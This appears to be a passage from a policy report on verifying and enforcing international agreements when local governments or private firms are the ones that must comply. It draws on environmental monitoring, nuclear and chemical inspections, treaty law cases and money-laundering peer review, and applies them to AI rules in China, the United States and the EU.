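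Paying auditors centrally helped in Gujarat, where auditors also faced repeat measurements and could lose money for inaccuracy. Central payment was not enough to keep China's station operators independent, because cities could give them other business. A government that wants independent checkers therefore needs to consider everything the inspected party can offer them, including future work.

Sending data directly to the central government corrected a large error almost immediately. Beijing also learned from the same network that pollution was returning after the inspections, but knowing this did not prevent it. With accurate data, a central government can see where to act, but it still needs the will and authority to act.

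Only the Gujarat trial assigned the new rules at random, so it gives the strongest evidence of cause, at least for the whole package of rules in two industrial regions over two years. The evidence that automation improved reporting is nearly as strong, because the reported figures jumped on known dates while satellite readings did not, but it does not show that automation reduced pollution. The studies of inspections and private operators are more open to other explanations, because emission limits were tightened at the same time as the inspections and cities chose whether to hire private operators.

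### From domestic reforms to checks between rivals

In each of these reforms, one government had power over both the inspectors and those they inspected. The Gujarat board could withdraw an auditor's certificate, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the utilities of about 10 per cent of the plants in the sample. Beijing could take control of monitors away from cities and punish city officials. Rival states have no common authority with such powers. They would learn more about each other from better inspection reports, but the Gujarat results suggest that information changes behaviour mainly when a serious penalty is likely to follow.

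The rules for inspectors are easier to transfer. Two states could pay inspectors from a common fund, assign them by lot and send a second team to repeat some of their measurements. In Gujarat, similar rules improved the reporting of audit firms that kept filing misleading reports where the rules did not apply, so the method does not depend on finding unusually honest inspectors. It does require the inspected party to accept inspectors it did not choose, which the Gujarat board could impose on a plant by letter but a rival state would have to agree to. A government could impose similar rules on AI companies within its own country. If those companies chose and paid their safety auditors, the auditors would have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's.

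A state that relies on another country's regulator could also ask how that regulator pays and assigns its inspectors and re-checks their work. The answers would help the state judge the regulator's figures, even without the right to visit the plants. But a central government with honest data may still not share them. Greenstone and colleagues cite a report that China was reluctant to let other countries verify its carbon emissions until the Paris climate agreement.

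China's air-quality data became public partly because another state published its own measurements. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine particles, and four US consulates later did the same. The US readings were typically higher than the official ones, which made the Chinese public doubt the official figures. Greenstone and colleagues credit these readings with starting the change in how China reported pollution. By 2020 anyone could follow hourly data from more than 1,600 Chinese stations online.

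## How existing treaties bind provinces, states and private plants

Under international law, a national government is responsible even when its provinces are the ones ignoring an agreement. Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* bars a country from using its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, and under Article 29 a treaty normally applies to a country's entire territory. The United States never ratified the convention, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds countries without a treaty.

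International law treats the acts of local governments as acts of the state. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts at the United Nations, applied this principle to every state organ, including those of a "territorial unit", in Article 4 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The commission was summarizing a long line of cases. In 1951 a tribunal held Italy responsible for a decree issued by the autonomous region of Sicily. In 1929 another held that a federal state answers for its member states even if its constitution gives the central government no control over them. So if a treaty had banned new coal plants in 2015, each permit Shanxi's environmental bureau issued for one would have put China in breach, even if Beijing had ordered the bureau to refuse.

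The rule does not extend to private companies, whose conduct does not normally count as the state's. The same is true of state-owned companies, except in special cases, such as when they exercise governmental authority or follow the state's instructions.

### What a government owes for its companies

Governments usually have a duty of *due diligence* over private conduct, which means they must take reasonable steps to prevent others from causing harm but need not guarantee that they will cause none. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, set out this duty in detail in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

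According to the court, a government must pass laws that cover private as well as public operators, monitor and enforce compliance, and stay vigilant enough to make the system work. It becomes responsible if it fails to take all the measures within its power, not simply because harm occurs. It then answers for its own failure to regulate rather than for the company's emissions.

The court expects more from states with money and developed institutions, but a lack of means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption. It also expects more as scientific knowledge improves. By this reasoning, a government that has seen air measurements pointing to illegal emissions from its factories must do more than one with no such evidence. Verification can therefore add to a government's legal duties as well as reveal what its companies are doing.

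Advisory opinions are not binding, and this one concerns environmental harm. A court might apply similar reasoning to AI, but none has yet had to.

Treaties can also demand more than due diligence. The Montreal Protocol requires each party to "ensure" that its production of CFC-11 does not exceed zero. On a plain reading, the illegal production in eastern China put the country over its limit, however hard Beijing had tried to stop it. The duty to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable" is much closer to due diligence, so deciding whether China breached it requires judging how much effort China made.

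A treaty capping the size of AI training runs could require each government either to ensure that no lab exceeds the cap or only to take reasonable measures to prevent it. Under the first rule, evidence of one oversized run would prove a breach, but a government unsure that it could control its labs might refuse to sign, or might sign and fail. Under the second, a government that tried and failed would still be in compliance, so other states would have to examine its inspections, prosecutions and budgets to find out whether it had tried.

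### A judgment that Texas did not carry out

The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires police who arrest a foreigner to tell the person promptly that they may contact their consulate. In the United States, most police work for states and cities, and many did not give this notice. Mexico sued, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice found in *Avena* that the United States had violated the treaty in the cases of 51 Mexicans sentenced to death. The court ordered the United States to review their convictions and sentences but let it choose how.

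President George W. Bush accepted the *Avena* judgment and issued a memorandum in February 2005 stating that state courts would give effect to it. The highest criminal court in Texas refused to do so for José Medellín, whom the state had convicted of murder, because he had raised the treaty too late under Texas law. In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Texas. The majority agreed that *Avena* bound the United States internationally, but held that state courts did not have to apply it because Congress had passed no law to implement it and the president could not override state law on his own.

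Mexico returned to the ICJ in June 2008. The *Medellin Appendix* (2008), a set of litigation documents, lists a 17 June letter from the US secretary of state and attorney general to the governor of Texas, Rick Perry. In it, they asked Texas to comply with the ICJ (The Austin Chronicle, 2014). On 16 July the ICJ ordered the United States to take all necessary measures to prevent Medellín's execution until he had received his review. Texas executed him on 5 August.

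In its *Judgment of 19 January 2009*, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had breached this order and repeated that domestic law could not relieve the country of its obligations. The United States had agreed that *Avena* imposed an "obligation of result", so its efforts to persuade Texas were no defence.

Texas has executed six of the Mexicans covered by *Avena*, none of whom received the review, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Foreign Nationals and the Death Penalty*. One was Edgar Tamayo, executed in January 2014. Secretary of State John Kerry had warned that the execution could make it harder for US officials to help Americans abroad, according to the Center's *Secretary of State John Kerry Urges Texas to Reconsider Death Sentence*. Oklahoma responded differently under the same federal law. In 2004, after the ICJ's ruling, its governor commuted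 the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, another of the 51.

The case only partly fits Putnam's idea of involuntary defection. The president wanted to comply and could not, but Congress could have compelled Texas to hold the reviews. Members introduced several bills to do so, but none became law. Mexico also complained that the federal government had not supported Medellín's final request to the Supreme Court for a delay. In a similar case in 1998, the secretary of state asked Virginia to postpone the execution of Angel Breard, a Paraguayan, while the Justice Department opposed a postponement in the Supreme Court. Institutions within a central government can have different aims, and a foreign state may be negotiating with the one that cares most about the treaty.

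The original violations took place far below the level of governors or presidents. Of more than 160 death sentences for foreigners, the Death Penalty Information Center knows of only seven cases in which the authorities fully complied with the notification rule. Records from a lawsuit in New York showed that in one year, the city's police made more than 53,000 arrests of foreigners and logged a notification in four. Some officers may have given the notice without logging it, but a gap this large suggests that most did not know about the rule or did not apply it.

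In 2005, after *Avena*, the United States withdrew from the protocol that gave the ICJ jurisdiction over such disputes, so Mexico could not bring a new case of the same kind.

### Whether the centre can legislate

The US Congress had the power to implement *Avena*, but Canada's central government has signed treaties that its parliament had no power to carry out. In 1935 it ratified three international conventions on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages, and Parliament passed laws to implement them. Two years later, in the *Labour Conventions* case, the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, struck the laws down. It held that the central government could make treaties on any subject, but that only the provinces could legislate on subjects the constitution had given them, including most labour law.

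Canada was still bound by the three conventions. Its federal government has since usually sought the provinces' agreement before ratifying treaties on matters under provincial control. This slows ratification but makes its treaty commitments more reliable.

Other federations have settled the question differently. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law protecting migratory birds because it implemented a treaty, although lower courts had struck down a similar law passed before the treaty. In 1983 Australia's High Court ruled four to three that the central government could stop Tasmania from building a dam, in part because a treaty protected the area as a World Heritage site.

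An agreement that the European Union concludes binds its member states as well as its institutions, and the European Commission can sue a member that does not comply. If the member ignores a judgment against it, the EU's Court of Justice can fine it. The first such fine concerned a rubbish dump on Crete. The court ruled against Greece in 1992 and rejected its argument that local people had opposed other sites. In 2000, with the dump still in use, the court fined Greece €20,000 for each further day of delay.

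The US federal government had no comparable fine to impose on Texas. But the EU took eight years to reach that point, and an AI lab can finish a training run in months.

A government considering an AI agreement with a federation could ask to see the implementing law before the agreement takes effect. Seeing the law would not prove that anyone will enforce it, but the request would have exposed the problem in *Medellín*, where the United States had no implementing law.

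### Federal clauses

Some treaties reduce the duties of federal states through a *federal clause*. Under Article 34 of the World Heritage Convention, a typical example, a federal state has the same obligations as any other party on subjects within the central legislature's power. If a subject falls to its member states instead, and the constitution does not oblige them to act, the central government need only inform them of the treaty's provisions and recommend adopting them.

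Suppose an AI treaty with such a clause required every large data centre to register its chips. In a federation where only the provinces could pass such a law, the central government would fulfil its duty by writing to them. If they all ignored the letter, no data centre would have to register its chips, and the country would still have complied with the treaty.

The case for these clauses is that some federations would otherwise stay out of a treaty. A recommendation to the provinces may achieve something, and the central government avoids making a promise it cannot keep. The main objection is that the clauses reward decentralization. A unitary state must comply fully, while a federal state need only recommend action to its provinces on subjects they control, yet both enjoy the benefits of the treaty. A government that wants to avoid an obligation also gains a reason to leave the subject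 to its provinces.

Such a clause would probably give little relief to the countries that matter most for AI. The US Congress can regulate commerce between states, which covers most of what a large AI company does, so the United States would owe full compliance. China has a unitary constitution, so it would also owe full compliance, even if its provinces were ignoring instructions.

Article 50 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights extends the treaty to all parts of federal states without exception. But when the United States ratified the covenant in 1992, it added an "understanding" that state and local governments would implement the provisions within their jurisdiction.

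World trade law offers a compromise that an AI agreement could copy. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) need only take the reasonable measures available to it to make its local governments comply, but if they still do not, other members can claim compensation or, with the WTO's approval, withdraw trade benefits of similar value. The harm from an illegal training run would be much harder to estimate than the exports lost in a trade dispute.

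### Nuclear inspectors and national accounts

These legal rules do not give other states a way to check what is happening inside a factory. Nuclear safeguards are the best-developed system for doing so. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. The checks cover private plants as well as state-owned ones.

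Each state must first build a national system to account for its nuclear material. Plant operators measure what they hold and report it to the national authority, which sends the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors then visit the plants, compare the operators' records with the state's declarations, weigh and sample material, and check the seals and cameras they left behind on earlier visits. For each part of a plant, they calculate

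material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 900 kg and ends with 590 kg, then 10 kg is missing. The IAEA considers 8 kg enough that someone might be able to make a bomb. But the shortfall may be only a measurement error. A large plant might extract 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel, and an error of 1 per cent would be 80 kg, ten times the IAEA's threshold. Inspectors therefore watch the places where someone could remove material, as well as checking the accounts.

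IAEA safeguards combine indirect verification, through the national authority's accounts, with direct verification at the plant. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also discusses this choice for AI agreements. The IAEA's standard agreement requires the agency to make independent measurements, so it cannot simply accept the national figures. China's reporting on HFC-23 included no independent measurement, and the first outside check came from air samples.

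Two regional bodies go further. In the EU, inspectors from the nuclear energy community Euratom can enter private plants directly, and the European Commission can itself penalize the companies. In 1990, after the operator of a German fuel plant exported nuclear material without declaring it, the Commission placed part of the plant under outside administration for up to four months. Argentina and Brazil, which had been nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The IAEA also carries out its own checks in both countries.

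The system's worst failure was in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre, south of Baghdad, and found nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors had checked the accuracy of Iraq's declarations but had little power to find out whether they were complete.

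The IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must declare more of their nuclear research and industry and give inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. South Korea brought the protocol into force in February 2004. That August it disclosed that scientists at a government research institute had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000 without reporting it. The amount was far too small for a weapon, and the IAEA's board did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. The government said it had not known about the enrichment. If that is true, it learned what its own institute had done because the protocol required a fuller declaration.

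### China's civil nuclear sector

Writers on AI treaties sometimes cite China's civil nuclear power as proof that Beijing can regulate a dangerous industry well. The safety record supports them, since China has built one of the world's largest reactor fleets without a publicly known serious accident. The national regulator has its own regional offices and stations inspectors at the plants, so it depends less on local officials than the environmental inspectors who oversaw coal plants did.

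China never decentralized nuclear power the way it did coal. A few centrally controlled state companies own almost all the reactors, and the State Council approves each new project, whereas provinces could approve coal plants themselves after 2014. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Beijing froze plans for reactors in inland provinces. Several of those provinces had already spent money preparing sites and lobbied to continue, but they did not get their reactors for more than a decade.

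International inspection also contributed less to this success than it may appear. As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, China does not have to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. It offers a list of facilities, and the IAEA inspects only a few of them. In any case, safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, and reactor safety is mainly the national regulator's job.

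In 2021 foreigners learned of damaged fuel at the Taishan nuclear plant in Guangdong through a French company, not an inspector. The company, which had helped to build the plant, had asked the US government for permission to share technical information. China's nuclear regulator then confirmed that about five of more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged, which was a minor problem.

The sector is therefore good evidence that Beijing can control a small number of large, expensive sites that it owns and licenses, but weaker evidence that it can control private labs or data centres that provinces compete to attract.

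### Inspecting chemical companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match for private industry, because many ordinary factories make chemicals usable in weapons. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. Each party must make the treaty's prohibitions part of its criminal law, so they apply to every person and company on its territory. It must also set up a national authority, which collects declarations from companies and passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

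Even this basic step took a long time. Some 25 years after the convention took effect, about 120 of the 193 parties had laws covering all the measures the OPCW regards as essential. In the United States, Congress passed its law in 1998, and the government did not submit its main declarations on private industry until 2000, three years after the deadline.

In a typical year before the COVID pandemic, OPCW inspectors made about 240 routine visits to industrial sites, out of roughly 5,000 open to inspection. At that rate, an average plant would be inspected about once every 20 years, although inspectors went more often to plants with more dangerous chemicals. Under the treaty, the host state gets 120 hours' notice for most plants. A company could hide a good deal in five days, but it would struggle to remove every trace of a chemical from its pipes.

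Because companies worried that inspectors would steal trade secrets, the convention allows *managed access*, which lets a plant cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and put away papers, or limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. If a plant withholds access during a challenge inspection, the state must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. AI labs would want similar protection for their models and code, though logging off computers can hide far more from inspectors in a data centre than in a chemical factory.

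A *challenge inspection* is the strongest tool in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any party can demand one at any site on another party's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No government requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Accusing another state is politically risky, and an inspection that finds nothing may embarrass the accuser. The right to demand an inspection may still deter violations, but no one can measure how much.

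In a challenge inspection, the treaty also allows the host to take account of its constitutional duties on property rights and searches. When the US Senate approved the treaty, it required the government to obtain a criminal search warrant before a challenge inspection if the owner refused entry. It also barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Congress then let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Other states could cite these exceptions to justify restricting access themselves.

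In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered how far the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention reached. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of a woman who was having a child by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under this law, and she received a six-year prison sentence.

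All nine justices sided with Bond, but for different reasons. The majority held that Congress had not clearly intended the law to cover a local assault, which Pennsylvania could prosecute itself. It did not decide whether a treaty can give Congress powers it otherwise lacks, and so left *Missouri v. Holland* in place. Three justices would have gone further, including Justice Scalia, who argued that a treaty gives Congress no additional power to legislate.

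*Bond* did not affect inspections of chemical plants, which Congress can regulate as part of interstate commerce. The same should be true of large AI labs and data centres. The case would matter more for an AI treaty that covered local matters, such as what an individual may do with a downloaded model.

### Grading enforcement as well as law

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the major economies set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, relies almost entirely on indirect verification. It examines how well governments supervise their banks, but has no right to inspect the banks itself. Experts from other member countries study a government's laws and spend about two weeks in the country interviewing officials and companies. The members then discuss and adopt the experts' report.

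Since 2013 the FATF has graded countries on 40 recommendations about laws and institutions and, separately, on 11 outcomes, such as whether supervisors make banks report suspicious payments and whether courts convict money launderers. To grade the outcomes, assessors ask for evidence such as inspection records, prosecutions and confiscated money.

In a 2022 review, the FATF found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions. But 97 per cent of the 120 jurisdictions assessed had only low or moderate grades for how well the private sector prevented money laundering. A system that graded the laws alone would have missed most of the implementation gap.

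The FATF may put a country with poor grades on its "grey list" for closer monitoring, which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with it. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Because the whole country bears the loss from weak enforcement, the finance ministry has a strong reason to press regulators and local officials to improve it.

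The FATF has also exposed a gap caused by American federalism. Companies register with individual states, and most states did not ask who really owned them. The FATF's 2016 report gave the United States its lowest grade for this, although the federal government had long campaigned against money laundering abroad. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners to the US Treasury, and the FATF raised the grade in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies from the requirement. The peer review had helped to produce a federal law where the states had not acted, but it could not keep the executive branch from abandoning most of that law.

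Peer review is also slow. A country's full evaluations have typically come about ten years apart, with shorter follow-up reports in between. Governments can prepare for the assessors' two-week visit by passing laws and opening cases shortly beforehand. Assessors can judge enforcement against money laundering because most countries have years of inspections and convictions. AI regulators have hardly begun to build such a record.

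## Local governments and AI rules in China, the United States and the European Union

The division of authority over AI is new in all three jurisdictions, and the central government in each could fail to keep an AI agreement for a different reason. Chinese provinces and cities have built more data centres than Beijing wanted. Several American states have passed stricter rules for AI companies than the federal government wants. EU member states agreed to enforce a common AI law, but many missed the deadline for appointing authorities to do so.

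### China: provinces compete to carry out the plan

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Such plans set goals and let local governments decide much of how to meet them. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) describes how provinces and cities carry out these plans through subsidies, tax breaks and technology parks. Local governments steer private AI companies mainly with money and selective oversight, and the state typically holds only a minority stake in these companies.

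Officials also compete to show enthusiasm. In April 2025 President Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China must plan the construction of computing infrastructure, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings to implement Xi's instructions on AI. Lingua Sinica describes these meetings as *biaotai*, a public declaration of alignment with the leadership.

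A plan of this kind works as a list of priorities. A mayor can see from it which projects Beijing favours, but not how many other mayors are about to choose the same one. Huxiu's *500 AI computing centres nationwide* (2026) cites a count showing that 119 of China's 293 prefecture-level cities mention AI in their latest five-year plans. Drones and small aircraft are more popular, with 257 cities mentioning them.

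In 2022 Beijing launched a programme to move data centres to western regions with cheap power and designated eight national hubs. Shaanxi was not among them, but it built 22 large data centres in the hope of joining later, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. Much smaller places are also pursuing computing projects. Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, reported that the coastal town of Shatian would host a 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) computing park, due for completion by 2030.

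A November 2026 editorial in the financial newspaper Yicai blamed the duplication on local governments' interest in tax revenue and GDP figures. Sheng, Wang and Long (2026) argue in the same newspaper that many local governments treat AI centres as a replacement for the property industry, which used to provide growth and revenue. They say about 35 per cent of investors are governments or government financing companies. But a centre with 1,000 AI chips needs only a few dozen staff, so an official judged on investment can benefit from a data centre that does little for local residents. In Guizhou, a poor south-western province with dozens of data centres, GDP grew by an average of 7.4 per cent a year over the past decade while wage growth was the second lowest in the country, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026). Guizhou also has one of the heaviest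 debt burdens of any province.

### Idle centres and a shortage of good chips

*Making 500 AI computing centres useful and profitable* (Guo 2026) reports that China had more than 500 AI computing centres in operation by June 2026, and that customers used only 36.8 per cent of the chip-hours available in 2025. Yet demand for the best chips exceeds supply. Centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are nearly full, while many with lesser brands stand idle. The Central Party School's newspaper, *Study Times*, explained in November 2026 that local investment companies had bought mid- and low-grade chips that could not keep up with large models. Location is also a problem, because western China has 32.6 per cent of the country's AI computing capacity but, by Guo's figures, only about 11 per cent of the demand.

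Figures for how busy the centres are depend heavily on the definition. At the end of June 2026, machines filled 71.4 per cent of the rack space in China's data centres. A Tencent manager quoted in *Beware the computing bubble* (2026), a post republished by Huxiu, put the average use of AI chips at 30 per cent. He reached that figure by multiplying two others:

share of capacity with work to do (0.5) × speed achieved as a share of rated speed (0.6) = 0.3.

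On his numbers, about half the capacity was idle, not 70 per cent. A local official who counted racks could truthfully report that a centre was mostly full, even if its chips were little used.

Beijing has tried several times to slow the rush to build data centres. From March 2025 the state planning agency examined new projects more strictly and barred local governments from taking part in small ones, Reuters (2025) reported. By then the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres of various kinds. That July, Xi asked a meeting on urban development whether every province should be developing industries in AI, computing power and electric vehicles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). The Strategist reports that cities also may not add large data centres if their existing ones run at below 50 per cent of capacity.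 In July 2026 the central government began requiring companies to plan new data centres together with renewable power projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026).

These measures have had some effect. Reuters found more than 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023, though some local governments may have cancelled only because they no longer expected good returns. But construction continued. Sheng and colleagues cite a November 2024 survey that found nearly 150 AI centres in operation and almost 400 planned or under construction. Huxiu gives more than 500 in operation in June 2026 and almost 400 still to come. If the two counts are comparable, new projects replaced earlier ones about as fast as those opened. The *Economic Daily*, a central government newspaper, was still warning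 regions against blind expansion in May 2026, and *Study Times* repeated the warning six months later.

But Beijing wanted construction to continue. China's AI computing capacity rose by 177 per cent in the year to June 2026, and China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) presented this as a success. A spokesman for the planning agency said in June that market forces would play the decisive role in further construction, China.com.cn reported. Beijing objects to wasteful centres but encourages useful ones, and a city can always describe its project as useful. The rush to build is therefore weak evidence that local officials would defy a clear prohibition, though it is good evidence of what they respond to.

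### Who enforces AI rules in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the central internet regulator, leads on rules for AI models. Since August 2023, a company has had to file any generative AI service that could influence public opinion with the regulator before offering it to the public. The company applies through the regulator's provincial office, which does a first review and sends the application to Beijing. If a product is built on a model that another company has already filed, its provider usually only has to register the product with the province. The provincial offices also answer to the provincial Party committee, so they have two superiors, as China's environmental bureaus do.

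Officials reviewing these applications concentrate on what a model might output. The national standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, but it does not require companies to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The system suggests that Beijing can make AI companies follow detailed rules when it cares about the subject. Beijing has less control over what happens inside a lab, because the filing rules do not apply to a model that a company trains but never offers to the public.

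China's planning agency and its local counterparts approve data centre projects and review their energy use, while the industry ministry licenses operators. If Beijing promised to register every large cluster of AI chips, it would probably need the local planning offices to find them. In some places, the city government helping to find a cluster would also own part of the data centre that houses it.

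### The United States: states ahead of Washington

Congress has passed no law on the safety of *frontier models*, the most capable AI models, so several states have written their own. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that Illinois approved a bill requiring outside evaluations, a requirement that legislators in California and New York had considered and dropped. Michigan and Massachusetts were still debating similar bills in mid-2026.

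The federal government has tried to limit these laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to create a task force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, just as President Bush could not override Texas law in *Medellín*. The White House therefore asked Congress in March 2026 to replace the state laws with a lighter federal framework.

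US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would freeze state laws on AI development in exchange for twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

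*Congress wrestles with AI development* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt to override state laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect state laws to remain a patchwork after the change, though they think a federal standard has become possible.

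The dispute matters for an international agreement because the states are building a capacity that the federal government lacks. If the United States promised to tell other countries about serious AI incidents, California's reports would be an obvious source. Congress could remove that source by freezing the state laws without providing a replacement. The federal government also could not order state officials to enforce the agreement, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that it may not compel state officers to run a federal programme. It would have to hire its own inspectors or persuade the states to help.

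The US federal government has more direct power over individual labs. According to CSIS, it used export controls on 12 June 2026 to bar non-US citizens from accessing two of Anthropic's most advanced models. The action affected one company and needed no help from state governments.

Like Chinese provinces, American states compete for data centres, mostly with tax breaks. More than 30 states offer them, and Virginia's legislative auditors put the cost of its exemption at $928 million in the 2023 financial year. But American residents can object more freely than Chinese ones, and Chen contrasts Chinese officials who welcome data centres with American communities that fight them. A county may refuse a project that the governor courted, so local governments are less likely than in China to approve data centres unchecked.

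### The European Union: a common law and 27 enforcers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, divides enforcement by subject. The European Commission alone supervises *general-purpose models*, which can perform many tasks and include the models behind chatbots. National authorities enforce most of the rules on finished AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or helps run medical devices.

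Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to appoint these authorities, and the Act requires it to give them enough money and staff. Denmark passed the necessary law in May 2025. Germany, France, Italy, Poland and the Netherlands were among the many that missed the deadline. Italy's law followed in September 2025, while the German cabinet did not approve a draft until February 2026. Germany's delay was partly due to an early election in 2025, which shows that a country can fall behind on its obligations without any local interest in breaking them.

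In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for *high-risk systems*, those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Its reasons included unfinished technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. Rules for systems used in areas such as hiring and policing moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The postponement spared companies from rules that nobody was ready to enforce, but it also meant that governments did not face the consequences of being late.

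The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer must notify the Commission of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

EU governments had reason to keep this task away from a single national regulator. Under the EU's privacy law, the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters takes the lead, and for many American technology companies that country is Ireland. In December 2020 the Irish regulator proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other European regulators objected, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. Governments also protect their own companies. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of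 the models that the Commission now supervises, when France and Germany each had a promising developer.

Member states compete for computing power too. The Commission invited proposals for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each and received 76, for sites in 16 countries. It planned to support up to five.

### Does the environmental evidence carry over to AI?

Local officials gain investment and prestige from AI projects, much as Chinese provinces did in the coal boom. Central governments may find AI easier to control than coal, because there are few frontier labs, their training sites are large enough to see from space, and national leaders follow the labs closely. These reasons apply much less to ordinary data centres.

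| | Coal plants in China | Ordinary data centres | Frontier labs and their training sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Roughly 1,000 typical stations' worth of capacity | Thousands in China alone | Perhaps a few dozen labs worldwide |
| Ease of measurement | Outsiders can observe construction and some emissions | Building and power use are visible, but the work inside is not | Same, though few sites are large enough to qualify |
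| Local gain | Construction, jobs and coal sales | Construction and tax revenue, but few jobs | Prestige, investment and sometimes part-ownership |
| Central attention | Weak until the surplus was large | Growing since 2025, mostly about waste | Strong, but mainly aimed at helping labs succeed |

Most local data centres are too small to train a frontier model. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The time a centre would need is

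calculations needed ÷ (number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved).

A modern AI chip is rated at about 10¹⁵ calculations per second and might achieve 40 per cent of that during training. At that rate, a centre with 1,000 chips would take about eight years to reach the Californian threshold, whereas one with 100,000 would take a month. A government enforcing a cap on the largest training runs could therefore ignore most local centres and concentrate on a few big ones.

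But local governments are starting to build big data centres. The county of Jiashan, next to Shanghai, has opened the first phase of one with a reported capacity of 15,000 petaflops, or 1.5 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second, according to Chen. On the same assumptions, it could reach 10²⁶ calculations in a little over six months, or in half that time once the county doubles its capacity. In Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, data centres in operation or planned total about 12.5 gigawatts, Huxiu reports. Beijing could easily find these sites, but it would need the cooperation of local officials who had staked a great deal on them.

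The number of sites also matters less if inspectors cannot measure what happens inside. China reported far less HFC-23 than scientists measured in the air, even though experts visited its HCFC-22 plants every year. Similarly, satellite images can show an AI training site's building and cooling equipment, and its electricity bill shows roughly how hard the machines are working, but neither reveals whether the machines are training a large model or answering users' questions.

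China's nuclear industry is a more encouraging comparison than coal, because Beijing controls the nuclear companies and approves each reactor itself. China's leading AI labs are mostly private, but they depend on scarce chips, on government permission to serve the public and on the goodwill of leaders who could ruin them. If Beijing wanted to stop a particular lab from starting a large training run, its record with reactors would probably be a better guide than its record with coal.

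It is harder to predict whether Beijing would want to stop a breach. A leader who watches AI closely to win a race might tolerate a breach that helps a national champion. Close attention also did not make Beijing respond quickly to overbuilding. It stopped the coal boom about 17 months after handing approval to the provinces, but did not tighten control of data centres until three years after launching its western computing programme. The same doubt applies to Washington, where the current administration has made winning the AI race a central aim, and to European governments with a promising company at home.

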